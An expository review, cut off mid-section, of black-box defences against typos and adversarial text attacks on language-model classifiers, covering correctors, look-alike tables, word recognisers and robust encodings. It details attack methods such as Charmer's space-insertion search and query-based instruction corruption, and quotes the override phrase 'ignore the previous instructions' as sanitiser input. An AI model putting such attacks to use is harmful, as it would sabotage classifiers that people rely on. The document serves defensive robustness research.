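# Black-box defences against corrupted text in language-model classifiers

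## What text corruption does to a classifier, and what a black-box defence can change

An instruction-tuned model is a language model trained to follow written instructions. It can serve as a classifier. The user describes the decision, lists the permitted answers, adds a text, and reads the model's reply as a label. This requires no training examples or task-specific program, but the label depends on the exact wording of the prompt, and people make typos. Text corruption is any change to the wording or spelling of an input that leaves its meaning clear to a human reader, whether the change is accidental or a deliberate attack. It can lower a classifier's accuracy by anything from one percentage point to most of its original value.

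Many users reach a model only through a chat window or a programming interface and cannot retrain it. They can still use a black-box defence, which changes the model's input or how they combine its answers. Such a defence needs no access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its gradients (how its error responds to small changes) or its internal states.

### The tasks

Most experiments on these defences use three kinds of task. In an entailment task, the model decides whether one text follows from another. For example, "The ferry sank off Belgium in 1987" entails "A ferry sank in the 1980s". In a paraphrase task, the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. "How can an adult learn to swim?" and "What is the best way for a grown-up to learn swimming?" are paraphrases. In a sentiment task, the model decides whether a text is positive or negative, and the correct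 label for "Two hours I would gladly have back" is negative.

The test items usually come from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a public collection of language tests from 2018. *Generating Training Data with Language Models* (2022) and *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describe its datasets in similar words. The item counts come from *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of damaged instructions.

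| Dataset | Task | What the model decides | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | entailment | whether a premise entails a hypothesis | 277 |
| MNLI | entailment | whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither | 1,000 |
| QNLI | entailment | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 1,000 |
| MRPC | paraphrase | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 408 |
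| QQP | paraphrase | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | whether a film review is positive or negative | 872 |

Gains on the small sets need careful interpretation. One RTE item is worth 0.36 of a percentage point, so a two-point gain there amounts to five or six more correct answers. All six datasets are also old and public, so a current model may have memorised parts of them.

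### Instruction and text

Zhu, Wang and colleagues write the input as [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the text to classify. For sentiment, one of the instructions in Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues' *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) is "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'", followed by the review. Damage to P can affect every item in the dataset because the same P precedes each one, whereas damage to x affects only one item. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, a character-level attack changed "Evaluate" to "Evaluane" and "classify" to "clahsify", and a word-level attack produced "Estimating the emotion of the given text". They did not allow attacks to change the label words.

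In *PromptRobust*, which tested six models of the time on thirteen datasets, attacks that substituted words in the instruction reduced performance by about a third on average, and attacks on single characters reduced it by about a fifth. The loss over all the attacks varied widely between models, with Vicuna, a small open model, losing 69% and GPT-4 losing 8%. However, GPT-4 was tested only on instructions that the attack had tuned against its predecessor, ChatGPT, so a direct attack might well have reduced its performance more.

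The instruction and the text to be classified pose different problems for a defender. Whoever runs the classifier writes the instruction once and can proofread it, but the texts come from strangers and arrive by the thousand.

### Kinds of corruption

The common character-level accidents are hitting a neighbouring key and typing two letters in the wrong order. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate both in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, turning "explains" into "expkains" and "melted" into "meltde". They also insert spoken fillers such as "um", which lengthen a prompt without damaging any word. Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, add scanning errors (the letter O in place of a zero), words split in two and words left out.

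Word substitution swaps a word for a near-synonym. The attack program TextFooler picks replacements with similar word vectors (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning), while BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context. An attacker can also keep the original wording and append "and true is true" several times, or a random web address, to distract the model from the original text.

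Some of these edits do change the meaning. Singh and colleagues' list includes swapping a word for its antonym, which can turn a positive film review into a negative one. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran 14 attack methods on GLUE tasks and showed the results to human annotators. Only about a tenth of the corrupted items kept their original label according to at least four out of five annotators, and Wang and colleagues discarded the rest. The discarded items had changed in meaning or misled the annotators too, so on many of them a classifier that "fails" may have read the text correctly. Robust accuracy on unfiltered attacks therefore understates what a classifier can do, and a defence that restores the old label on an item whose meaning has changed is not necessarily an improvement.

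Corruption also does much more harm when an attacker chooses its location than when it falls at random. *Adv-BERT* (2020) reports a test of this on SST-2 with BERT, an older language model that researchers train separately for each task. BERT classified 92.9% of the clean reviews correctly. A single typo lowered that to 86.1% when it was in a random word, 69.0% when it was in the word with the most influence on the prediction, and 91.7% when it was in the least influential word. The experimenters used the model's gradients to measure each word's influence.

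An attacker without access to gradients can search by trial and error. Agrawal and colleagues start from a clean instruction, generate many single edits, keep the one that hurts accuracy most, and repeat from there until they reach a fixed number of queries. A less demanding method is to ask a language model to rewrite the text in a way that keeps its meaning but changes the classifier's label. Test sets can also include attacks chosen because they worked. *Adversarial GLUE* keeps an automatic attack only if it fooled three related models, and on it the average score of ELECTRA, which was not one of the three, fell from 93.16 to 41.69. Ordinary typing errors are not selected this way, so they are unlikely to cause such a large drop.

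### How one typo becomes several tokens

A language model normally receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. The model looks up a learned vector for each number and computes its output from these vectors. Frequent words usually have their own token, but the tokenizer has to build most misspelled words from several smaller pieces.

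Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) show this in *TokSuite* with the typo "doctro". GPT-4o's tokenizer encodes "doctor" as one token but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". The tokenizer of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives a worse example, in which "youneg", a typo for "young", becomes "you" and "neg". It is worse because the model was trained on many uses of "you" that have nothing to do with age.

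Language models can tolerate unusual token splits. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models internally reassemble words from single characters. According to *Broken Tokens?* (2025), this tolerance appears mainly with instruction tuning, and models without it could not produce sensible output from the same input. Those experiments changed only the splits, whereas a typo also changes the letters. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the damage they measured to the splitting.

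A typo can also do harm without splitting a word into more tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of their 14 small models answered incorrectly, although both words are single tokens. A dictionary lookup will not flag "weak" either, because it is a correctly spelled word.

Recent models remain vulnerable to corrupted text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. With a tenth of the words damaged, its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 72.3% under keyboard slips and to 75.2% under letter swaps, while fillers left it almost unchanged at 83.5%. They also tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, on BoolQ and three reasoning benchmarks. Keyboard slips lowered its average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with extended reasoning switched on. These tasks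 are more demanding than sentiment labelling, and the GPT-5.4 runs used a small subset.

Singh and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that generative models other than Llama are fairly robust. They compared the vectors that models compute for clean and for corrupted text, on a scale where 100 means the same direction. An embedding model from OpenAI scored 98 with one kind of corruption and 95 with two, while Llama 3 scored 50 and 39. But the label can change even when the vector barely does. BERT also scored 98 in their test, yet a single well-placed typo lowered accuracy by 24 points in a model from the same family.

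### What the defender may do

The defender sees an input without knowing whether it is corrupted or what the clean version was, but can still try four things. The first is to edit the input before classification, with a spelling corrector or a language model that rewrites it. Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, use a language model and call the method purification. They use a separate prompt to have the model undo possible attacks while changing as few characters as it can, then pass the result to the classifier. The second option is to leave the text as it is and add a warning or worked examples to the prompt. The third is to call the model several times on altered copies of the input, and the fourth is to combine the answers, most simply by majority vote.

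Fine-tuning the classifier on corrupted examples is not a black-box defence, because it changes the weights. The alignment method that Agrawal and colleagues tested for comparison is also excluded, since it trains small add-on weights until a corrupted instruction produces nearly the same internal state as the clean one. Damping the model's attention to suspicious tokens is excluded for the same reason.

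The black-box restriction applies only to the classifier. A defence is still black-box if the defender trains a separate model to repair text and sends the repaired text to the classifier through an interface.

### Four measures

Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to a clean input $x$, $x'$ the corrupted version of $x$, $y$ the correct label and $N$ the number of items. $A_{\text{clean}}$, $A_{\text{corr}}$ and $A_{\text{def}}$ are the model's accuracy on clean inputs, corrupted inputs, and corrupted inputs with the defence in place.

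Robust accuracy is the share of corrupted inputs that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of items with } f(x')=y}{N}$$

Attack success rate looks only at items the model got right when they were clean, and gives the share of those that it then gets wrong:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number with } f(x)=y \text{ and } f(x')\neq y}{\text{number with } f(x)=y}$$

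Performance drop rate is the fraction of clean accuracy that corruption removes. Recovery is the share of the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy that a defence closes, and it is negative if the defence widens the gap:

$$\text{performance drop rate} = 1-\frac{A_{\text{corr}}}{A_{\text{clean}}} \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}-A_{\text{corr}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corr}}}$$

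Suppose a model labels 100 reviews three times over, with these invented results:

| Reviews | Clean | Corrupted | Corrupted, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong |
| 16 | right | wrong | right |
| 10 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 6 | wrong | right | right |
| 14 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Clean accuracy is 80%. Corruption lowers it to 60% and the defence brings it back to 72%. To score the defence on attack success or performance drop, one puts its answers in place of the undefended ones:

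| Measure | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 72% |
| Attack success rate | 26/80 = 32.5% | 14/80 = 17.5% |
| Performance drop rate | 1 − 60/80 = 25% | 1 − 72/80 = 10% |
| Recovery | – | 12/20 = 60% |

An author could truthfully report the same result as a gain of 12 points, a fall of 15 points in attack success, or a recovery of 60%. A reader who sees these numbers in three different papers will think the defences differ.

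Readers also cannot convert one measure into another from the published averages, because they need the joint table to know how many items the model got right only after corruption. Here there were six such reviews. They raise robust accuracy but do not count towards attack success, so attack success exceeds the performance drop.

The drop rate also depends on which clean accuracy is the baseline. Agrawal and colleagues measure a defended model's performance drop against its own clean accuracy, with the defence switched on. If the invented defence also lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 78%, its drop rate by that formula would be 1 − 72/78, or 7.7%. This looks better than 10% only because the defence made the model less accurate on clean text. The choice hardly matters in their experiments, because no method changed clean accuracy by more than a point.

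The number of labels also affects the relative drop in accuracy. A model that falls from 90% accuracy to guessing loses 44% of its accuracy on a task with two equally common labels, and 63% on one with three, such as MNLI.

Recovery also has a weakness, because it is divided by the accuracy gap that corruption causes and becomes unstable when that gap is small. A recovery percentage is close to useless unless the gap is reported with it. If corruption lowers accuracy by only two points on 100 items, one item changes recovery by 50 percentage points. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they intervened on a model's internals. With 100 questions and a gap of 14 points, the 95% confidence interval for one recovery figure ran from −625% to −64%.

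### When a defence pays

All four measures leave out what a defence does to clean inputs, and in most applications the clean inputs are the majority. Say a defence gains $g$ points of accuracy on corrupted inputs and costs $c$ points on clean ones, and a share $p$ of all inputs is corrupted. Overall accuracy then changes by

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,c$$

which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{c}{g+c}$$

With $g=10$ and $c=1$, the break-even share is 1/11, or about 9%. If only 5% of a user's inputs are corrupted, the user would do better without that defence, even though it gains ten times as much on a corrupted input as it loses on a clean one.

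The result is very sensitive to $c$, which papers often report in an appendix or not at all. Agrawal and colleagues report average accuracy on clean instructions of 80.1% with no defence, 80.0% when the model itself repaired the instruction, and 79.1% when a version fine-tuned to repair instructions did so repeatedly. With a gain of ten points, a loss of 0.1 points would put break-even at 1%, and a loss of 1.0 would put it at 9%.

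A defence cannot recover more accuracy than the corruption removed, unless it also corrects errors the model made on clean text. *Adv-BERT* reports that one random typo lowers accuracy by 6.8 points and one targeted typo by 23.9. A defence that repaired every typo but lowered accuracy on clean text by one point would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about 13% of inputs contained random typos, or more than about 4% contained targeted ones. The same spelling corrector may be worth running on a service under attack but not on ordinary customer mail.

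Applying the defence selectively lowers the break-even point. If a detector flags a share $h$ of the corrupted inputs and a share $a$ of the clean ones, and the flagged inputs gain and lose as much as the average, break-even moves to $ac/(hg+ac)$. A detector that catches 80% of corrupted inputs and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would lower break-even from 9% to about 1.2%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the corrupted texts a detector misses tend to look normal, as when "weak" replaces "week".

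## Spelling correctors and other fixed cleaning rules

The simplest kind of input purification is a program that applies the same rules to every text before the classifier reads it. It takes little compute, needs no language model, and always gives the same output for the same input. But the rules don't depend on the task, or usually on the surrounding words, so the program also damages correct words.

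### A cleaner, step by step

Computers store each character as a number, its Unicode code point, and different code points can look alike on screen. A typical cleaner therefore starts with Unicode normalisation. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode recognises two types of equivalence, canonical and compatibility. *Stringalign* (2026) gives examples of both. The letter Å can be one code point or an A followed by a separate ring, and these two forms are canonically equivalent. An ornamental Gothic T is only compatible with a plain T. NFKC, the normal form that most cleaners use, merges both types.

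The first step does not merge look-alikes from different alphabets. Unicode encodes the Cyrillic а and the Latin a as separate letters, so the second step needs a table matching each look-alike to the letter it resembles. The third step deletes invisible characters and stray symbols. The fourth flags every word missing from a dictionary, and the fifth replaces each flagged word with a dictionary word. Here, the replacement is the word that needs the fewest letter changes, or the more common one if two are equally close.

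Suppose the dictionary holds 10,000 common words and the cleaner receives two invented inputs. The first is an entailment pair. Its premise is "Dr Winther taught chemistry in Graz untill 2004", with a Cyrillic а in "taught", an invisible zero-width space inside "chemistry" and the year in full-width East Asian digits. Its hypothesis is "Dr Wintner was a techer". The premise does not entail the hypothesis, because Winther and Wintner are different people. The second input is a favourable film review, "Slow openning, but the fin@le is a total banger".

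| Step | Entailment pair | Film review |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | wide digits become "2004" | no change |
| Look-alike table | Cyrillic а becomes Latin a | no change |
| Stray characters | the zero-width space goes | "fin@le" becomes "finle" |
| Dictionary check | flags Winther, Wintner, Graz, untill, techer | flags openning, finle, banger |
| Replacement | Winter, Winter, Gray, until, teacher | opening, fine, danger |

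The classifier now receives "Dr Winter taught chemistry in Gray until 2004" and "Dr Winter was a teacher". The cleaner has undone all five pieces of damage and in doing so merged two people into one, which changes the correct answer to entailment. If both texts had named Winther, the same false repair would have changed both and probably done no harm. The cleaner turns the review into "Slow opening, but the fine is a total danger". A current language model would very likely have interpreted the original correctly.

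With a larger dictionary, a spelling corrector would leave more names and slang unchanged, but it would also miss more typos, because many rare words are one letter away from common ones.

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns spoken-style commands to robots, lists cases where spell correction replaced a rare but valid object name with a more common word, and cases where it missed corruption that mixed letters with digits. *Best Preprocessing Techniques for Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment in which every cleaning step except spelling correction and slang conversion improved the results of Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts.

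### How far the character rules go

The first three steps have worked better than the last two, because an invisible character or a Cyrillic letter inside an English word is almost never intentional. Most recent tests concern detectors of machine-written text, which are classifiers but not instruction-tuned models. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a look-alike attack fooled one such detector 41% of the time. The rate was still 41% after NFKC normalization but fell to 2% with a look-alike table.

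A longer table can do more harm than a short one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compares a hand-picked table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list of confusable characters. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the short table 61.8%, yet the full list failed to restore detection. It also caused four of nine detectors to flag more unaltered human-written text as machine-generated, while the short table did this to none. A likely reason is that the full list also links ordinary characters, such as the digit 1 and the letter l, and so changes text that needs no correction.

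The effect of an empty table depends on the classifier. In *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025), a fraud filter built on hand-designed features caught 93.12% of altered fraudulent emails with a full table and 50.72% with an empty one. A filter based on word counts stayed near 99% in both cases.

The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) goes further and strips accents, which would turn "Müller" into "Muller". An earlier version of that system also cleaned the classifier's training text, a choice that users of a hosted model don't face. The cleaning turned out to be a mistake because it removed the damaged examples the classifier could have learned from.

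None of these rules touches a plain misspelling, which consists of perfectly ordinary letters.

### Learned word recognition

A dictionary lookup considers one word at a time. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) replaces it with a small neural network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. The network builds on an earlier design that represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. Swapping inner letters therefore doesn't change the network's input, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation.

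The researchers trained the recogniser to restore film reviews that they had corrupted themselves, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It outputs "unknown" for any other word. They tried three ways of handling these words: passing them through unchanged, replacing them with the neutral word "a", or consulting a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words from a larger collection of reviews. All three are black-box defences.

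For comparison, they used After the Deadline, the best free spelling corrector they could find. The attacker tried every permitted one-letter edit (a swap, deletion, insertion or replacement with a neighbouring key) until the label changed. For two-letter attacks, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched for a second. The classifier was BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 reviews, and the table gives its accuracy in per cent.

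| In front of BERT | No attack | One letter | Two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The neutral-word version recovered 66% of the accuracy lost to one-letter corruptions, against 48% for the ordinary corrector. It did so even though it got more words wrong than the version with a second recogniser (10.6% against 6.9% in a test with heavy corruption).

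Pruthi and colleagues explain the difference by what they call sensitivity. Take a sentence $s$, make $n$ corrupted copies $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ of it, run them all through the recogniser, and count how many different inputs reach the classifier:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of different inputs reaching the classifier}}{n}\right]$$

Each different input gives the attacker another chance, so a wrong correction that is always the same gives the attacker fewer chances than a correction that is usually right but varies. For classifiers that read pieces of words, such as BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words passed through unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word.

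The order reverses on clean text, where the neutral word loses 2.0 points and the pass-through version loses 0.5. By the break-even formula, the neutral word gives a net gain only if attacks make up more than about 6% of inputs, compared with about 2% for the pass-through version.

The neutral-word version reduced clean accuracy more on paraphrases, from 89.0% to 84.0% on 200 MRPC pairs, because it overwrote correctly spelled names. News sentences contain many names, and two sentences that differ only in a name are not paraphrases. Passing unknown words through did not reduce clean accuracy, and accuracy under a two-letter attack was still 81.5%, compared with 31.0% for undefended BERT.

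### One code for many spellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) takes the idea of low sensitivity to its limit. Its system groups easily confused words into clusters and replaces every word in a cluster, and every typo of those words, with a single code, rather than guessing the intended word. If all versions of a sentence with typos produce the same codes, an attacker cannot change the classifier's answer by adding typos.

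One method starts with the 100,000 most frequent English words and links any two that share a possible typo. For example, "at" and "abet" can both become "aet". The safest version gives the same code to all the words in a chain of links, but the chains grow long. "At" and "about" share no typo, yet they get the same code because the rare word "abet" links to both. The classifier then cannot tell "at" from "about", so it loses information even when the text is clean.

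The authors call the two aims stability and fidelity, and they score a clustering on each:

$$\text{Stab}=-\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)| \qquad \text{Fid}=-\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w-\mu_{c(w)}\rVert^2$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ and $B(w)$ is the set of codes that its typos can reach, so stability is best when each word's typos can reach only one code. The vector $v_w$ represents the word, and $\mu_{c(w)}$ is the frequency-weighted average of its cluster. Fidelity is therefore worst when two frequent words share a code, and drops only slightly when a rare word joins a frequent one. The algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster, repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union most improves $\gamma\,\text{Fid}+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$, and stops when no merger helps.

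When the weight $\gamma$ is zero, the system's accuracy on SST-2 is almost the same under attack as on clean text, and both are low. As $\gamma$ rises, clean accuracy improves but the gap between the two widens, so accuracy under attack first rises and then falls. Jones and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.3$.

Their attacker could make one edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. That gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions. The encodings map these to so few distinct codes that the authors could check them all and report exact worst-case accuracy. For 66% of SST-2 reviews and 25% of RTE pairs, every permitted version produced the same codes. For the other systems they could search only some of the versions, so the true worst-case accuracy is lower than the figures shown. The corrector in the table is the neutral-word recogniser of Pruthi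 and colleagues.

| Accuracy (%) | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked | Corrector, clean | Corrector, attacked | Encodings, clean | Encodings, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 8.7 | 89.6 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 10.0 | 80.9 | 30.1 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 17.4 | 87.6 | 52.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 0.7 | 75.9 | 23.0 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 0.7 | 80.5 | 32.3 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
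| RTE | 71.1 | 1.8 | 54.9 | 21.3 | 59.2 | 49.8 |
| Average | 86.2 | 6.6 | 78.2 | 35.3 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The corrector does much worse here than in its original test because the attacker may now damage every word instead of one or two. The encodings are far more robust, but they reduce clean accuracy by 10.1 points on average, with the largest losses on entailment tasks. On RTE, which has two labels, a worst-case accuracy of 49.8% is no better than guessing. Paraphrase and sentiment tasks probably lose less because a few surviving words are often enough to determine the answer, whereas entailment can depend on a single preposition or name.

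Robust encodings are also not a fully black-box defence, because the classifier has to learn what the codes mean. Jones and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on encoded text. Each code is an ordinary word, the most frequent in its cluster, so a user could send encoded text to a hosted model, but the model would have trouble interpreting it without that training. In one published example, the encoder turned the undamaged phrase "embark a major career" into "embark a mother center". A classifier can learn that "mother" sometimes means "major" if it is trained on enough examples.

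### What happens when the attacker stops following the rules

Both teams restricted their attackers. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists five limits. The attacker may not edit the same word twice, change a word's first letter, change its last letter, or edit words of fewer than four letters, and may use only lowercase English letters, which rules out spaces and punctuation. Jones and colleagues did allow edits to three-letter words.

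Their own attack, Charmer, needs only the classifier's scores for each label. It inserts a space at every position, including between letters, to find where the classifier is most sensitive. At the 20 most sensitive positions, it tries deletion and every character that occurs in the dataset. It keeps the edit that does the most harm, then repeats the process, up to ten times on SST-2. They tested it against BERT alone, BERT behind the recogniser, and BERT trained on robust encodings. The figures in every row but the first are attack success rates.

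| | No defence | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 92.43 | 88.53 | 83.94 |
| All five limits | 96.65 | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Same word twice allowed | – | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Short words allowed | – | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| Last letter allowed | – | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| First letter allowed | – | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Any character allowed | – | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| No limits | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

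With all the limits in force, the encodings are a nearly perfect defence. If reviews misclassified before the attack count as errors, accuracy under attack is about 83% with encodings, 26% with the recogniser and 3% with neither. Without the limits, accuracy is zero in all three cases, and the attack needed only 1.28 edits on average against the recogniser.

Spaces do so much damage because both defences treat anything between two spaces as a word. Charmer changed "charming" to "ch rming", which the recogniser corrected to "cold running". The encodings turned "asto nding" into "also nothing". In another review, a one-letter edit that satisfies all five limits changed "astounding" to "antounding", which the recogniser corrected to "annoying". A wrong correction like this can be worse than the typo, since "antounding" might still have been classified as positive.

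Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that these defences give a false sense of robustness. They recommend training the classifier on attacked examples instead, which is not a black-box defence.

### Does this matter for ordinary typos?

People who mistype are not trying to fool anybody, but it is doubtful that their errors mostly stay within the limits. The limits come from research on reading, which found that people can follow text with jumbled letters if the first and last letter of each word stay put. They reflect which errors are easy to read more than which errors people make. "Teh" breaks two of them. If slips fell evenly on the letters of a six-letter word, a third would hit an end letter, and stray spaces in the middle of words are also common.

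The first half of the reply is stronger. An attack success rate of 100% means that for each review the search found at least one harmful version. An average SST-2 review offers Charmer roughly 12,000 single edits, and the success rate would be the same whether one of them does harm or half of them do. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, a paper on image generators, argue for measuring that proportion directly. For a classifier $f$ and a text $x$, the quantity they want is

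$$R(x)=\sum_{x'}\Pr(x')\,\mathbf{1}[f(x')=f(x)]$$

where $\Pr(x')$ is the probability that ordinary typing turns $x$ into $x'$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is one if the label stays the same and zero otherwise. They consider worst cases neither necessary nor realistic as a standard, because every practical application tolerates some risk. The difficulty is that somebody has to supply the probabilities, and must leave out the slips that change the meaning, as when "a red ball" becomes "a red bell".

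So Abad Rocamora and colleagues are right about spam filters, content moderation and any other system with an opponent, who will soon learn to attack with spaces. Their test doesn't measure how much a corrector helps with accidental typos, but its accuracies on clean text are discouraging for that use too. In the *Adv-BERT* experiment, one typo in a random word lowered BERT's accuracy by 6.8 points. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' test, the encodings lowered accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews by 8.5 points, so they would reduce accuracy overall even if every review contained such a typo and they repaired them all. The recogniser lowered it by 3.9 points. Even if it recovered all 6.8 points on reviews with a typo, more than a third of reviews would have to contain one before it raised accuracy overall. After the Deadline lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in the earlier test, so a conventional corrector,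 or a recogniser that leaves unknown words alone, is the more sensible choice for ordinary mail.

### Cleaning in front of instruction-tuned models

These experiments with correctors all used BERT. Instruction-tuned models are hardly safer without a defence. The faster version of Charmer made Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from Meta, misclassify 95.5% of the SST-2 reviews it had classified correctly, with an average of 2.6 edits. But a corrector may help instruction-tuned models less than BERT, because their training text contained many misspellings, and it may harm them more when it inserts a wrong word that reads fluently.

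There seem to be few tests of fixed cleaning rules applied before text reaches a language-model classifier, and the results are mixed. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on BoolQ, a spell-checker closed 30% of the performance gap caused by keyboard slips but widened the gap caused by letter swaps.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) describes two cleaners for a model that picks one of several named options. The first deletes zero-width spaces, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words, and reduces a word repeated three times to one. It also drops any sentence containing a phrase typical of attempts to command the model, such as "ignore the previous instructions", "override" or "the correct label". Its designers looked at only some of the attack types and recorded a digital fingerprint of the code before they had any results on the others, so they could not adjust the rules afterwards.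 This is a fairer test than most correctors get. The paper's subtitle gives the result: "Sanitisers Miss Unseen Generalisations". The second cleaner has broader rules, which its designers wrote with the full list of attacks in mind.

They also tried renaming the options A, B, C and so on before each call, so that an option's name planted in the text no longer matches any option. This partly helped against planted sentences, did nothing against character edits, and made attacks through the options' descriptions more successful.

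Rules that delete whole sentences can do more harm than a bad spelling correction, particularly in entailment tasks. For example, the first cleaner would delete the premise "The Senate voted to override the veto" because it contains one of the forbidden words, and the model would have to judge the hypothesis without a premise.

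## Replacing a damaged word with its nearest neighbour

The last step in a dictionary cleaner is to replace a suspicious word with one from its list, and there are usually several candidates. Nearest-neighbour correction measures how far the damaged word is from each word in a vocabulary and substitutes the closest one. The result depends on the distance measure, and the usual measures can give different replacements even for a four-letter word.

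### Three measures of closeness

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another. The basic version allows insertions, deletions and substitutions, and a common extension also counts a swap of two adjacent letters as one change. Frequency-weighted edit distance shortlists words by spelling and then favours common ones, because a typo is more likely to come from a common word than a rare one. Vector distance ignores spelling and compares word vectors, so "film" is close to "movie" and far from "firm".

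Suppose someone types "The winning gaol came in the last minute". "Gaol" is a British spelling of "jail", so a dictionary check finds nothing wrong. If some other check flags the word, its replacement depends on the measure:

| Measure | Replacement for "gaol" |
|---|---|
| Edit distance, swaps not allowed | "gal" or "gall" (one change; "goal" needs two) |
| Edit distance, swaps allowed | "goal", "gal" or "gall" (one change each) |
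| Most frequent word within one change, swaps allowed | "goal" |
| Most frequent word within two changes | "all" |
| Vector distance | "jail" |

Only the third rule gives the right word. Allowing one more change would make it fail, because dropping the g and turning the o into an l gives "all", one of the most common words in English. Vector distance fails because a search by meaning finds words like "jail", "jailhouse" and "slammer", which the Visual Thesaurus lists under *gaol*.

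Programming Praxis' *A Statisticle Speling Korrecter* (2009) describes a simple frequency rule by Peter Norvig. The rule returns any known word unchanged. Otherwise, it looks for candidates one change away, and tries two changes only if it finds none. This prevents it from replacing "gaol" with "all", but also leaves "gaol" uncorrected.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, give the weighting a probabilistic form. For a typed word $x$, the program chooses

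$$\hat{w}=\arg\max_w P(x\mid w)\,P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of the word $w$ and $P(x\mid w)$ is the probability that someone who means $w$ types $x$. In their example the typed word is "acress". Multiplied by a billion, the product is 2.8 for "across" and 2.7 for "actress", so the program picks "across", although the text is about a "stellar and versatile acress". If $P(w)$ also takes account of the words on either side, they favour "actress" by more than a hundred to one.

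Spelling errors often produce valid words like "gaol"; Jurafsky and Martin cite studies in which 25% to 40% of errors did so. To catch these errors, a program has to check every word, which makes it even more likely to wrongly change names and rare words. Conservative systems therefore replace a word only when the alternative is more probable by a set margin.

### Neighbours in meaning

An attacker who substitutes synonyms leaves no misspelling to correct, so two earlier methods searched for replacement words by meaning. Both used classifiers trained for a single task.

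*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduces a system called DISP. One BERT model, trained on artificially altered text, marks each word as altered or unaltered. For each word marked as altered, a second BERT model receives the two words on either side, with the word itself hidden, and predicts the vector of the word that belongs there. DISP then replaces the hidden word with the vocabulary word whose vector is nearest to the prediction.

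They tested it on SST-2 reviews with one alteration each. They made 50 altered versions of each review and, where possible, used one that changed the classifier's answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column also covers alterations that delete letters.

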